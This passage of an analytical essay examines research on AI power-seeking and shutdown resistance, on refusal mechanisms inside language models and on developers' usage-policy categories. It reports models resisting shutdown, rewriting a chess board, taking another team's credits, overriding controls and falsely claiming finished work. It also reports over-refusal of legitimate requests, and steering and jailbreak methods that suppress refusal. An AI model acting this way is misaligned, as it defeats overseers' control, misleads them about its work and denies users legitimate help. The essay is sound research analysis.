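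Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports a similar experiment on Gemini 2.5 Pro. At first, the model complied in only 7% of runs, by a strict measure that required it to immediately do what would trigger the shutdown and counted saving its answers first as a failure. Compliance rose to 84% when the prompt warned the model in advance and told it to comply, and to 100% when the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority and explained how to comply. It stayed at 100% when the prompt added that a newer model would replace Gemini.

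In the most informative version, the order to shut down arrived after the model had finished the problems, and Gemini, o3 and o4-mini complied in every run. A model that valued survival for its own sake should have had just as much reason to resist then as earlier. But the models may have doubted that the threat was real. Gemini's written reasoning often considered whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle, so its lack of concern about replacement is weak evidence against a survival drive.

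Google DeepMind concludes that ambiguous instructions explain the resistance better than a drive to survive does. Schlatter's team attributes it largely to a drive to complete the task. The remaining dispute is about what to expect next. One commenter on the post argued that resisting shutdown to finish a task follows the reasoning behind instrumental convergence, and that explicit instructions outweigh that reasoning for now. A co-author of the post replied by distinguishing "narrow" instrumental convergence, where a model sees that shutdown would stop its present task, from a "general" tendency to preserve itself that training might produce.

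If the reasoning stays narrow, a model that resists shutdown during a maths test has no reason to hoard money it doesn't need for the test. If the commenter is right, more capable models will instead infer that money and freedom help with many tasks, and the components of power-seeking should become more closely linked. The experiments used models from 2025, so the results are limited evidence about current ones.

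### The trouble with proxies

*Lessons from a Chimp*, by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, compares such experiments to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Several apes seemed to make rapid progress. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace reviewed recordings of a chimpanzee called Nim and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs. The Institute's researchers see a similar risk when an experimenter gives a model a goal, invents an obstacle and leaves an unethical way around it.

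Researchers often use refusing shutdown, or winning by illegitimate means, as a proxy for power-seeking. In one study of models playing chess against a strong program, o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games. But the study also counted unexpected moves as hacking, because the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, and such a move might just be a mistake. Even rewriting the board is a doubtful case of power-seeking, since the model gains nothing it can use outside the game.

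One objection to the shutdown experiments is that they give the model conflicting instructions, to finish a task and to let itself be shut down. Suppose a prompt tells a model to recommend one dessert but also mentions that another is better. Nobody would think the model dangerous if it wavered between them, yet on this view the two experiments are formally equivalent. The comparison is fair about motives but not about consequences, because an agent that disables a shutdown script has removed a safeguard whatever its reasons. A useful control would interrupt the model's task without threatening the model, for example by telling it to delete its unfinished answers. If it resisted this just as often, the original result would have little to do with self-preservation.

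### Do the components go together?

A limited literature search found no study that tests whether models that show more of one of these behaviours also show more of the others, or whether the behaviours share a direction in a model's activations. Researchers usually study them separately. *DISCO* (2025), for instance, uses separate sets of questions for power-seeking, wealth-seeking and corrigibility, which here means willingness to accept a change of goals. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) steers only responses to shutdown, in one small model, and notes that preferring to keep running doesn't demonstrate a self-preservation motive.

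*Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* (2024), which has the closest result the search found, steered Llama 2 along directions for power-seeking and wealth-seeking at the same time. Power-seeking scored 2.67, compared with 2.38 when only its own direction was used and 1.67 without steering. Wealth-seeking scored 2.30, compared with 1.89 and 1.46. Each direction seems to have strengthened the other behaviour, as we would expect if they overlapped. But the questions used to find such directions can be very similar. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) describes one set about whether the model wants more power and influence, and another about whether it wants more money and wealth. A direction for expressing ambition would raise both scores. Also, a model that says it wants money may never try to take any.

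Training can also test whether the components of power-seeking are linked. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) trained a model on short conversations that treated its continued operation as worth preserving. The model then defended its own continuation in new scenarios involving shutdown, replacement and lockout, most strongly when the training examples gave first-person reasons. Self-preservation can therefore generalise across situations, at least when someone has trained it into a model. If such a model also began to acquire money or access that its task didn't require, that would be much better evidence than the steering scores that the components are linked.

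*Instrumental Choices* gives weak evidence of a common factor. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 shortcuts, and their combined rate was higher than the other eight models' on all seven tasks. If taking resources and interfering with shutdown were unrelated, we would not expect the same models to lead on both. However, this compares the two models with the highest totals against the rest, and both come from one developer, which may have trained them in similar ways.

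The common factor may also have little to do with power. One of the Gemini models falsely reported that it had submitted an analysis, which neither completed the task nor gained the model any resources. A general willingness to break rules to get a job done, or to make it look done, would explain the false report, the unauthorised transfers and the overridden controls. A developer who catches an agent taking another team's credits should therefore check its other work for faked results as well as further attempts to gain resources.

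## Is refusal one process inside a language model?

Refusal once looked like the best example of a safety category that matched something simple inside a model. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) computed a direction in chat models' activations by subtracting the average activation on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones. Adding this direction made the models refuse harmless instructions, and suppressing it largely stopped them from refusing harmful ones. The researchers concluded that the direction was necessary and sufficient for refusal.

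This was stronger evidence than a successful probe, because changing the direction could both cause and suppress refusal. It also worked for many kinds of harmful instruction, as expected if one process produced all the refusals. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reported that models with very different architectures share a representation of refusal.

In the 2024 experiment, the models refused the harmful instructions and answered the harmless ones, so the direction could have represented harm, refusal or a mixture. The experiment also covered only refusals on safety grounds, so it did not show whether the same direction is involved when models decline because a request is incomplete, they lack the ability or they don't know the answer.

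### Judging a request and declining it

The direction found in 2024 is the sum of two parts:

$$\mu_{\text{harmful, refused}}-\mu_{\text{harmless, answered}}=(\mu_{\text{harmful, refused}}-\mu_{\text{harmful, answered}})+(\mu_{\text{harmful, answered}}-\mu_{\text{harmless, answered}})$$

Each $\mu$ is the average activation for one group of requests. The first bracket compares requests that differ in whether the model refuses them, and the second compares requests that differ in whether they are harmful. To separate refusal from harmfulness, researchers need harmful requests that the model answers, or harmless ones that it refuses.

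Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, examined activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting that ends the user's turn. At the end of the instruction, the activations grouped by harmfulness, so harmful instructions that the model went on to answer were still closer to other harmful ones than to harmless ones. By the end of the prompt, they grouped by whether the model was about to refuse or comply. In Llama 2, the harmfulness and refusal directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

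A model might represent one thing differently at different tokens, so the low similarity is only weak evidence that harmfulness and refusal are separate. Steering is a better test, but steering along either direction made the models refuse harmless instructions. Zhao and colleagues therefore asked the models whether a user's request could cause harm, and told them to answer "Certainly" or "No". When the user wanted to make a cake, steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction left it at "No".

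The cake example shows less than it seems, because "No" is also a refusal, and the refusal direction might make that answer more likely whether or not the model represented the request as harmful. The bomb example is more revealing because pushing the model towards refusal changed its answer from "Certainly" to "No", as if making a bomb were harmless. The refusal direction therefore doesn't represent a judgement that a request is dangerous.

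The refusal direction may not represent declining either. A reader of the online summary of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* pointed out that a model which answers "No" to a question hasn't refused to answer it. The researchers replied that "refusal direction" was mainly a functional description, and that the direction might work just by producing refusal words. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found something similar in a small model that sometimes declines questions it can't answer. The ten tokens that the model's abstention direction promoted most were all versions of "as", a typical opening for its refusals. The paper did not test whether this direction matches the one for harmful requests.

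Joad and colleagues also compared refused requests with answered ones, first among harmful requests and then among harmless ones, which gave a direction for each group. If refusing were the same internal event in both cases, the two directions should be nearly parallel, but their average similarity was only 0.24 to 0.28. The direction for harmless requests is harder to estimate because few of them were refused. Repeated estimates of it still had a similarity of 0.77 with one another, so noise probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The harmful requests the model answered may also have been milder than those it refused, in which case the comparison still mixes harm with refusal.

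### Checking what different refusals share

Joad and colleagues' eleven categories included incomplete requests, requests for things the model can't do, and questions that treat it as a person. Because the safety prompts came from four datasets, the detailed results allow a partial check on how much the shared pool of harmless prompts inflated the similarities between directions. The table compares the safety directions with the four non-safety ones, which all used refused prompts from the CoCoNot dataset and harmless prompts from the WildGuardMix dataset.

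| Source of the refused safety prompts | Source of the harmless prompts | Similarity to the four non-safety directions |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | XSTest | −0.06 to 0.24 |
| WildGuardMix | WildGuardMix | 0.13 to 0.31 |
| SorryBench (four categories) | WildGuardMix | 0.33 to 0.67 |
| CoCoNot | WildGuardMix | 0.55 to 0.72 |

The similarity rises as the sources overlap more. In the first two rows, the refused and harmless prompts come from the same dataset, so most differences in style between datasets cancel out. In the last row, the safety and non-safety directions both include whatever distinguishes CoCoNot from WildGuardMix, as well as what distinguishes refusals from answers. The safety prompts also differ in content, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the sources. But it suggests that much of the similarity between safety and non-safety refusals came from the choice of prompts.

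In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by giving each type of refusal its own closely matched harmless prompts. They built 213 sets of four prompts, with each set on a single topic. For instance, a set might include a request for the phone number of someone who doesn't exist and another for the number of someone whose privacy the model should protect, each paired with a similar request that the model could properly answer.

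The directions for the two types had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 in six models, three of which were versions of the other three with extra training in refusal. These figures are from the layer with the highest similarity, but similarity stayed fairly high in later layers. This is the best evidence that refusals for different reasons share a representation, because a common pool of harmless prompts can't explain it. However, the researchers kept only the sets in which all six models refused and answered as intended, and less clear-cut refusals may have less in common.

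Son and colleagues also report that each direction has a projection of 0.92 to 0.95 onto the direction halfway between them. That sounds like almost complete overlap, but it follows from the cosine similarity $c$:

$$\text{projection}=\sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}}$$

The projection adds no evidence beyond the cosine similarity because it can be calculated from it. A cosine similarity of 0.70 gives a projection of 0.92, and even two directions at right angles would have a projection of 0.71.

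Probes trained on safety refusals classified 80% to 86% of the knowledge cases correctly, while probes trained on knowledge refusals classified only 58% to 63% of the safety cases correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Son and colleagues infer that safety refusals rely more heavily on the shared component. But invented people and documents may also be easy to recognise, so a knowledge probe could learn to detect them and neglect the shared signal. The knowledge probes were right about 95% of the time on their own type, compared with 82% to 86% for the safety probes, which fits this simpler explanation.

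### How one control can serve many representations

A model can represent different reasons for refusing and still use a single process to decide whether to refuse. Suppose three numbers describe an activation. The first represents a push towards refusing, the second that the request is dangerous, and the third that the model lacks the knowledge to answer. Safety refusals have the direction (1, 1, 0) and knowledge refusals (1, 0, 1), with a cosine similarity of 0.5. If the model refuses whenever the first number is high enough, steering along either direction will increase refusals equally. The other two numbers will affect only the explanation the model gives.

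This would account for Joad and colleagues' finding that different directions have similar effects on refusal rates. But the effects are less uniform than the main results suggest. In those results, nearly every direction made Gemma refuse almost everything, which left little room for differences. With weaker steering, Gemma still refused every harmless test prompt under the direction for crime, but only 47% under the direction for incomplete requests, about the same as without steering. The researchers acknowledge that the directions differ at moderate strengths, but note that the curves have a common shape.

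Steering effects can also be similar without a shared representation, because unrelated signals could feed the same later step. Joad and colleagues' steering experiments are therefore evidence for a common decision. Son and colleagues' results with matched prompts add evidence that the representations leading to that decision also overlap.

The shared core of SAE features is harder to assess. Joad and colleagues listed the 1,000 features most associated with refusal in each category, and at one layer 893 features appeared in all eleven lists. But according to Khindkar and Povarova, only about 91 of the roughly 16,000 features in such an autoencoder are active at a time. A list of 1,000 may therefore include many features that hardly differ between refused and answered prompts, and these same features could fill the lower ranks of every list. Steering with only the top ten features from a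 category did increase refusals, much more than steering with random features.

The features' labels are also hard to interpret. An AI annotator described one feature as being about malware when it saw prompts about crime, but as being about attached media when it saw requests beyond the model's abilities. The feature may respond to something that both sets of prompts share, or the labels may be unreliable. Other features were specific to one category, such as requests to draw a portrait.

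In Son and colleagues' "commit-then-specify" account, the model first commits to refusing, and later layers specify whether the grounds are ignorance or a rule. In the final layers, the direction shared by both types of refusal favoured words like "sorry", while the difference between the types separated words like "presently" from words like "illegal" and "privacy". But activations usually grow through the layers, which by itself can make late differences look larger. A model that refuses because a request is dangerous must also have registered the danger before deciding, so the late layers seem more likely to supply the wording of the explanation than the reason for the refusal.

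### Does the style of a refusal reveal its reason?

When Joad and colleagues steered Gemma along the direction for questions that treat it as a person, all 25 of its refusals of harmful requests cited its own limitations. The directions for safety categories mostly produced refusals that cited harm or ethics. But in Llama and Qwen, refusals under the same "person" direction still cited safety most often.

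They also tested whether style depended on the topics of the prompts. For example, they rewrote safety prompts to invite a refusal based on ability while keeping the same topics, then recalculated the direction. Refusals that cited the model's limitations rose from 6 to 26 out of 50. Four of the six such rewritings shifted the style as intended, three of them only slightly, and the other two didn't work. Style therefore depends at least partly on the type of refusal.

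Khindkar and Povarova found a larger separation, about 75 degrees, between the directions for refusing harmful requests and for refusing questions about the model itself. But a second method, applied to the same few harmful and ordinary prompts, gave a harmful-request direction about 47 degrees from the first. Since two methods can differ that much on one category, the 75 degrees between categories is weak evidence of separate processes.

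Their experiment on wording is more informative. They pushed Gemma along the harmful-request direction while asking about topics such as its safety guidelines. It still refused in most cases, but its use of safety-related expressions rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, compared with 1.13 to 2.16 for random directions. When asked to reveal its guidelines, it introduced itself as Gemma without this intervention, but with it, it warned that it would not assist with illegal or harmful activities. The opposite change, from safety language to language about being an AI, was much weaker.

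The test used only ten prompts, and part of the increase came from stock phrases on the list of expressions, such as "I cannot provide". Still, the test shows that a model can give a reason for refusing that has little to do with the request. In a related test, Gemma declined to explain how to learn Spanish, calling it "a complex and potentially dangerous endeavor". Sorting refusals by what the model writes may therefore misclassify them.

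### Mistaken refusals and the assistant's persona

Models also refuse requests they should answer. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) studied cases where Llama 3.1 8B declined a legitimate task, such as translating a sentence, because the text mentioned something dangerous. They compared 48 of these mistaken refusals with 75 refusals of harmful instructions. The directions for the two kinds of refusal had a similarity of 0.41, but the researchers measured both against the same answered prompts, so even unrelated categories could reach that figure.

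The mistaken refusals were close to answered examples of the same task, and their direction varied by task. Maskey and colleagues conclude that refusals of harmful instructions have a general direction, while mistaken ones depend on the task. That may be right, but all 48 mistaken refusals came from two tasks, translation and sentiment analysis. A probe separated the two types of refusal almost perfectly from the first layer. The researchers suspect this reflects differences in wording. When they suppressed refusal in general, correct refusals fell by 45 percentage points and mistaken ones by 30.

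In the earlier result from Zhao and colleagues, at the end of the instruction, the model represented harmless requests that it went on to refuse more like other harmless requests than like harmful ones. It seems to have classified these requests correctly and refused them anyway. If so, training it further to recognize harmful requests might not prevent these refusals.

The persona a model adopts also affects whether it refuses. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* found that the direction for a compliant persona was roughly perpendicular to the refusal direction in two small models. Strengthening that persona suppressed refusal, although many of the replies were incoherent. Removing the persona's contribution in the later layers restored most of the refusals, while removing a random direction did not. The paper concludes that the models still computed a refusal but the persona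 kept it from reaching the output.

Part of that recovery is expected, because the researchers were removing something they had just added. The experiment still gives some reason to doubt that refusal is self-contained. A model could recognise a dangerous request and begin to refuse it, but still answer because of a process that isn't specific to danger.

### Where to split refusal

Under Craver's rule, which splits a category when several mechanisms explain it, whether refusal is one category depends on where its mechanism begins. If it begins when the model detects a problem with a request, there are several mechanisms, because detecting danger differs from detecting missing information. If it begins with the decision to decline, the evidence favours one mechanism, at least for refusals based on danger and on missing information. Mistaken refusals of harmless requests may not share this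 mechanism, because they have low similarity to refusals of harmful ones. If the mechanism also includes the assistant's persona, refusal may share much of it with other behaviour, such as agreeing with users.

Craver would expect the choice to depend partly on someone's purpose. A developer who wants to know how a change will affect a model's general willingness to help has good reason to keep refusal as one category. Son and colleagues suggest, for example, that training a model to refuse in general may affect both its safety refusals and its admissions of ignorance, although they didn't test this. But a developer fixing a particular fault should usually split refusals by reason. A model that invents answers has to get better at detecting when it lacks the information, and that improvement won't help a model that declines to translate a news report about a bombing.

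There is much less reason to split refusal by style, because the wording can change while the decision stays the same, and the link between the wording and the reason for refusing varies between models. The most defensible position is that refusal is one functional kind, with sub-kinds based on what leads to it.

### The requests that a model refuses

If a language model used a single process for refusing, we could infer little from that about the requests it refuses. A shop assistant may say "sorry, no" to a child who wants cigarettes, a customer who wants a discount and someone who wants a shoe that has sold out. These requests get the same answer but have little else in common.

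Zhao and colleagues found a similar difference inside models, where harmfulness directions varied more between categories of risk than refusal directions did. We would expect this if many sorts of request led to the same act. But some of the variation may come from vocabulary. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo*, a study of an open model at different stages of training, found that directions could identify prompts about violence or privacy almost perfectly before training had begun. An untrained network can't have learned what violence is, but different words still produce different activations.

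A model can also recognise that a request is harmful without refusing it. Some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusal) seem to weaken the refusal signal while leaving the harmfulness signal largely intact. A classifier that Zhao and colleagues built from the harmfulness signal in Qwen2 correctly classified 75% of jailbreaks that used persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content. *HARC* (2026) proposes training that links the harmfulness and refusal directions more closely, which would be pointless if they were already the same.

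Even a perfect representation of harm would not pick out exactly the requests that a model refuses. Models decline to reveal their hidden instructions or to describe pictures they can't see, and neither request need be harmful. Refusals also depend on what a developer's policy forbids. If a company told its customer-service model not to discuss competitors' products, the model would refuse more requests, though none of them would have become more harmful. It might still refuse questions about those products through much the same internal process that it uses to refuse a request for bomb-making instructions.

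## What kind of category is a harm category written by a developer?

A developer can expand the set of requests its model should refuse just by writing a rule. Governments classify drugs in a similar way. In the United States, a "controlled substance" is a drug that the law puts on one of five lists, called schedules. Heroin, testosterone and the sedative diazepam are all on them, though they differ greatly in structure and effect. Federal law excludes alcohol and tobacco by name. Even a chemist who knew everything about a molecule would have to check the schedules to tell whether it was controlled.

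The category still supports predictions. Until October 2014, American patients could get up to five refills on a prescription for painkillers that combine hydrocodone with another drug. The government then moved these products from Schedule III to Schedule II, which allows no refills. Christopher Jones and colleagues reported in 2016 that pharmacies filled 22% fewer prescriptions for them over the next year, mostly because refills had stopped. Opioid prescribing was already falling, so the new schedule may not explain the whole drop. The drugs' chemistry can't explain any of it, because it hadn't changed.

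### Kinds that depend on a rule

The philosopher John Searle analysed categories like this with the formula "X counts as Y in context C". Diazepam (X) counts as a controlled substance (Y) under American law (C). That status brings duties and penalties that don't follow from the drug's physical properties. People have to accept the rule, but they needn't apply it to each case. In Searle's example, a banknote that slips through a crack in the mint's floor is money even if nobody ever thinks about it. Likewise, heroin that nobody has found is a controlled substance.

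Khalidi distinguishes three sorts of social kind by how far they depend on people's attitudes towards them. A recession can happen in a society where no one has the concept of a recession. Money requires attitudes towards money in general, but not towards each note. Someone is a permanent resident or a prime minister only if people have the right attitude towards that particular person. Khalidi thinks a social kind can depend on minds and still be a natural kind. Prime minister isn't a natural kind, in his view, because the properties of the office are linked by convention, not causation.

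Requests that a developer prohibits are mostly like money. A request for a fake passport breaks Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) even if nobody at the company ever sees it. But developers also create statuses that are more like permanent residence. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) allow the company to let specific partners do things it otherwise prohibits, and a partner has this permission only once OpenAI has approved it.

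The philosopher Ron Mallon uses Boyd's idea of property clusters to explain how social categories can be stable. If everyone knows about a category, and knows that others know, people have reasons to treat its members in predictable ways, and institutions grow up around that treatment. Doctors, pharmacists, police officers and smugglers all act on the drug schedules. This mechanism is outside the drugs, but it causes drugs with little chemistry in common to share other properties, such as being kept in locked cabinets and selling at a high price on the street.

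Ian Hacking pointed out that such categories can also change their own members, which he called a looping effect. After psychiatrists publicised multiple personality disorder in the 1970s and 1980s, patients began to report more personalities, and psychiatrists revised their picture of the disorder to match. A drug can't respond to its label, but chemists have slightly altered banned molecules to keep them outside the schedules. In 1986 Congress extended the controls to close chemical relatives meant for human consumption.

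Users of language models also adapt to the rules. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by MLCommons, an association of companies and academics. Some of its prompts imitate a "naive" user who asks for something hazardous outright, while others imitate a user who knows a little about AI safety and offers a cover story, such as being a safety researcher. Users would not need a cover story if models answered everything. OpenAI and Anthropic also prohibit circumventing their safeguards, a category that would have no members if the other rules didn't exist.

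### Drawing the same line differently

AILuminate sorts hazardous responses into 12 categories, including violent crimes, hate, privacy and "specialized advice". *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Mattson, 2024) describes an early version with 13. The benchmark and the two companies' policies all cover medical advice, but they set different limits on it.

- OpenAI prohibits building or offering tools that give other people tailored advice of a kind that requires a licence, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved.
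- Anthropic lists what it counts as high-risk medical advice, such as diagnosing a condition or adjusting a dose. A qualified person must review the advice before it reaches a patient, and the patient must know that AI helped to produce it. General explanations of how a treatment works are exempt.
- Ghosh and colleagues accept medical advice if it comes with a disclaimer, for example a suggestion to consult a professional. They tell annotators not to consider whether the advice is correct.

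Applied to three replies that a company's health app might give, these rules produce the following results:

| Reply | OpenAI | Anthropic | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains how a blood-pressure drug works, with no disclaimer | Allowed | Allowed | Unclear |
| Tells a patient to double the dose, with a disclaimer but no clinician involved | Prohibited | Prohibited | Acceptable |
| Gives the same advice after a doctor has reviewed it, and discloses the use of AI, but has no disclaimer | Allowed | Allowed | Unacceptable |

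AILuminate's verdict on the first reply is unclear because, under its definition, both medical information and medical advice should carry a disclaimer, but only advice without one counts as unacceptable. Its verdicts on the other two replies are the opposite of the companies'.

The sorting rules differ because the companies and the benchmark have different aims, as Ereshefsky and Reydon would expect, so the reversal doesn't mean that anyone disagrees about medicine. The companies are regulating what their customers do, and can ask a customer to involve a doctor. An annotator for the benchmark sees only one prompt and one response, so they can't know whether a doctor was involved, but they can check for a disclaimer.

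The two companies also treat tax advice differently. In most American states, people can prepare tax returns for pay without a state licence, so OpenAI's clause on licensed advice wouldn't cover an app that told people what to deduct. Anthropic, however, lists advice on someone's own taxes as high-risk.

Their rules on weapons differ in a similar way. Suppose one customer wants help buying a hunting rifle legally and another, a licensed manufacturer, wants help designing one. Read literally, OpenAI's ban on "weapons development, procurement, or use" covers both requests, though OpenAI may not enforce it that strictly. Anthropic prohibits designing weapons, but it prohibits acquiring conventional ones only if the purchase is illegal or gets round regulations, so its rules exclude only the manufacturer's request. AILuminate covers the illegal manufacture of firearms and the creation of indiscriminate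 weapons, so it would allow both. All three prohibit help with making nerve gas.

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded* (Yi Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared policies from 16 companies with eight government policies and identified 314 risk categories. That number depends partly on how finely the risks were divided, so it doesn't directly measure disagreement between policies, but it does suggest that "harmful request" is a vague description unless a policy is specified.

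Disagreement between annotators is a separate problem. Ghosh and colleagues try to reduce it by telling annotators to apply the policy regardless of their own beliefs and to treat truly ambiguous content as benign. If annotators then agree, this shows that the rule is clear, but not that responses with the same label have anything else in common. People with access to birth records could agree perfectly about who was born on a Tuesday and still learn almost nothing else about those people.

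Some of the benchmark's boundaries are plainly stipulated. Under its definition, a damaging falsehood about a living person is unacceptable, and one about a person dead for at least 25 years is acceptable. The definition doesn't cover someone who died ten years ago.

### Moving the line without changing the model

Anthropic used to ban all content related to political campaigns and lobbying. *Anthropic updates AI rules to address rising safety concerns* explains that in 2025 the company narrowed the ban to uses that deceive people, disrupt democratic processes or target voters. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, reports that the latest policy, which took effect on 12 November 2026, also lifts the blanket ban on personalised vote targeting. A campaign that used the same prompt and model on consecutive days to write an honest leaflet for young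 parents in one district could therefore have broken the rules on 11 November and followed them on 12 November. OpenAI still prohibits political campaigning.

OpenAI's list of changes to its policy begins in February 2021, when the company clarified that customers could not build tools to generate tweets. The current policy has no such ban, though some tweet generators would break its rules on spam or campaigning.

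A boundary can move even when the developer leaves the policy's wording unchanged. Anthropic prohibits using its models to illegally produce or sell "controlled or regulated substances". When a government schedules a new drug, requests for help selling it can start to fall under this clause.

Changing a policy doesn't by itself change a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so a model may keep refusing what its developer now allows. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI admits its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec. Anthropic warns users that a blocked request hasn't necessarily broken its policy. The requests that a developer prohibits, those that its filters block and those that its model refuses are therefore three different but overlapping sets.

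The same request can also be allowed from one user and barred from another. Anthropic allows requests for help in finding a server's security flaws only if the server's owner has authorised the work and it is legal. It also lets security specialists and life scientists apply for adjusted safeguards, and some government customers negotiate their own terms. OpenAI's exceptions cover only the approved partner, use and conditions. The context C in Searle's formula therefore includes the date, the sender and any permission the sender has.

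These categories need not be arbitrary. Whether a food is poisonous depends on who eats it, but the harm is still real when chocolate kills a dog. A burglar and a locksmith may use the same technique, but the owner's consent makes a large difference to what happens next. A rule about authorisation is based on that difference, even though nobody can see it in the text of a request.

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values, one of which is minimising harm. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) explains that minimising harm means respecting firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. Most of the Spec's rules are still defaults.

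Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found the firmest limits unchanged. A rule about controlling side effects moved to a level that users can override, though this may make little practical difference. OpenAI's old list of the sources of risk separated misaligned goals, execution errors and harmful instructions. The new list combines the first two as failures that originate with the model, and splits harmful instructions by whether they come from users and developers or from third parties.

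OpenAI has merged two categories and split another, in both cases sorting risks by their source. That may help a model decide whose instructions to trust. But a model with a bad goal will probably need a different fix from one that makes a mistake, and Mowshowitz would put them in separate categories. The facts about models didn't change between the two versions, so the choice of categories seems to depend on the list's purpose.

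### More than a convention?

Khalidi's test gives sceptics their best argument. A person who breaks Anthropic's rules may lose access to its models, but that is because Anthropic wrote both the offence and the penalty into its policy. Otherwise, the prohibited requests have little in common. They range from spam and erotic chat to fake banknotes and nerve gas. Someone who learns only that a request is prohibited can't infer its topic, how much damage it would do or what sort of person sent it. Any generalisations about the whole set may also stop being true when the next version of the policy takes effect.

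This argument works for consequences in the rule, but not for all the others. The American drug schedules specify that a Schedule II drug can't have refills, but researchers had to measure how many fewer prescriptions pharmacies filled, because that depended on how doctors and patients responded. A developer's prohibition likewise has effects that nobody wrote down, such as users inventing research projects. Being prohibited is therefore projectible to some extent, but mainly for predicting how people will treat or disguise a request.

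Looping limits even these predictions. A filter trained on the cover stories users invented last year may miss this year's, much as a list of banned molecules misses the next variant. Developers can respond by describing an activity more generally, as Congress did to cover chemical relatives of banned drugs, but this makes the boundary less precise.

The case is stronger for some of the narrower categories. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) reports that state media outlets, propaganda offices and commercial firms had used the company's models to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites. Anthropic had already prohibited this under scattered rules about elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation. It has now combined those rules in a single section, which applies whether the aim is political or commercial, because it found the same methods being used for different purposes.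 If the methods really are the same, a way of detecting fake news sites that support a government should also help to detect fake review sites that promote a product.

One way to tell the two sorts of category apart is to imagine that the developer deletes the rule. Nerve agents would still block the same enzyme, and making them would still require particular ingredients and equipment. Networks of fake accounts would still have to hide that one organisation runs them. But without AILuminate's definition, nothing special would separate falsehoods about people who died 26 years ago from those about people who died 24 years ago.

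By this test, "prohibited by Anthropic" is an institutional kind, but some of the categories inside it also match causal differences that existed before anyone wrote a policy. Because a list of prohibited requests can mix both sorts, evidence about one entry may not apply to another. Researchers who build a set of "harmful" prompts should therefore record which policy they used and its date, and report results for each category separately. A prompt about targeting voters could count as harmful under one version of Anthropic's policy and harmless under the next, so a change in a model's score might reflect only the new labels.

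## Can training turn a policy category into a real kind inside a model?

If a developer trains a model on a policy that lists both spam and nerve gas, requests for help with either might come to have the same effect inside the model. The category would then have a causal basis that listing the two together didn't give it, though only in that model.

Developers train a model to follow a policy in several steps. People, or another model, apply the policy to example requests and write or choose an acceptable answer to each. Some developers instead use a grader, a model that reads the policy and scores answers. Post-training then adjusts the weights to make the favoured answers more likely. The developer tests the trained model for prohibited requests it answers and permitted ones it refuses, and adds similar examples to the next round.

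### Training as a homeostatic mechanism

This loop of testing and retraining fits Boyd's idea of a homeostatic mechanism fairly well. If a model starts answering some prohibited requests, a test should reveal this and more training should correct it. Most of this mechanism is outside the model, but Boyd's account allows for that.

But the loop can be unreliable. Anthropic found that when a developer's specification doesn't settle a conflict between two principles, the training signals become mixed and models resolve the conflict in different ways. Training order also matters. Son and colleagues trained models both to admit ignorance and to refuse on safety grounds, and the models lost much of their general ability only when they learned the safety refusals first.

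The correction also stops when the developer stops training for refusal. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), copies of one partly trained model received a final batch of either web text or safety text, followed by the same fine-tuning. After further training on unrelated arithmetic puzzles, the refusal rate fell by 18.2 percentage points in the web copy and 10.5 in the safety copy. Refusal therefore doesn't maintain itself, although some models keep more of it than others.

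Dog breeds need similar upkeep. A kennel club writes a breed standard, breeders choose which dogs to mate, and judges compare the offspring with the standard. Most breeds would stop being distinct within a few generations if dogs chose their own mates. Yet breeds support induction. Nearly all Dalmatians inherit a gene variant that raises the uric acid in their urine and can lead to bladder stones. No breed standard includes this trait, but a vet can expect it in a Dalmatian they have never examined.

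Kennel clubs also have a "toy group", which includes pugs and Italian greyhounds. Both are small, but the fact that pugs often struggle to breathe is no reason to expect the same of Italian greyhounds. People created both the toy group and the Dalmatian breed by writing rules, but selective breeding gave Dalmatians a shared biology, with effects that breeders did not intend.

If a policy category inside a model is like a breed, the requests in it should share an internal cause that also affects behavior the developer never trained. If it is like the toy group, the requests may have nothing in common except that the model refuses them.

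The analogy is limited because breeding changes the dogs themselves, while training changes the model, not the requests. Any kind that training creates would consist of the model's states and responses, and might not exist in the next model. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) collected four models' descriptions of their own safety rules for 45 categories of harm. All four descriptions gave the same type of rule, such as an absolute ban or a rule that depends on context, for only five categories. This is weak evidence about the models' internal states, since their behavior doesn't always match their descriptions, but it gives little reason to expect a single shared category.

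### Three things a model could learn

A model that refuses most of what a policy prohibits could have learned any of the following:

- **The policy's own boundary.** The model should refuse a harmless request that the policy prohibits and answer a harmful one that it allows, however the user words them.
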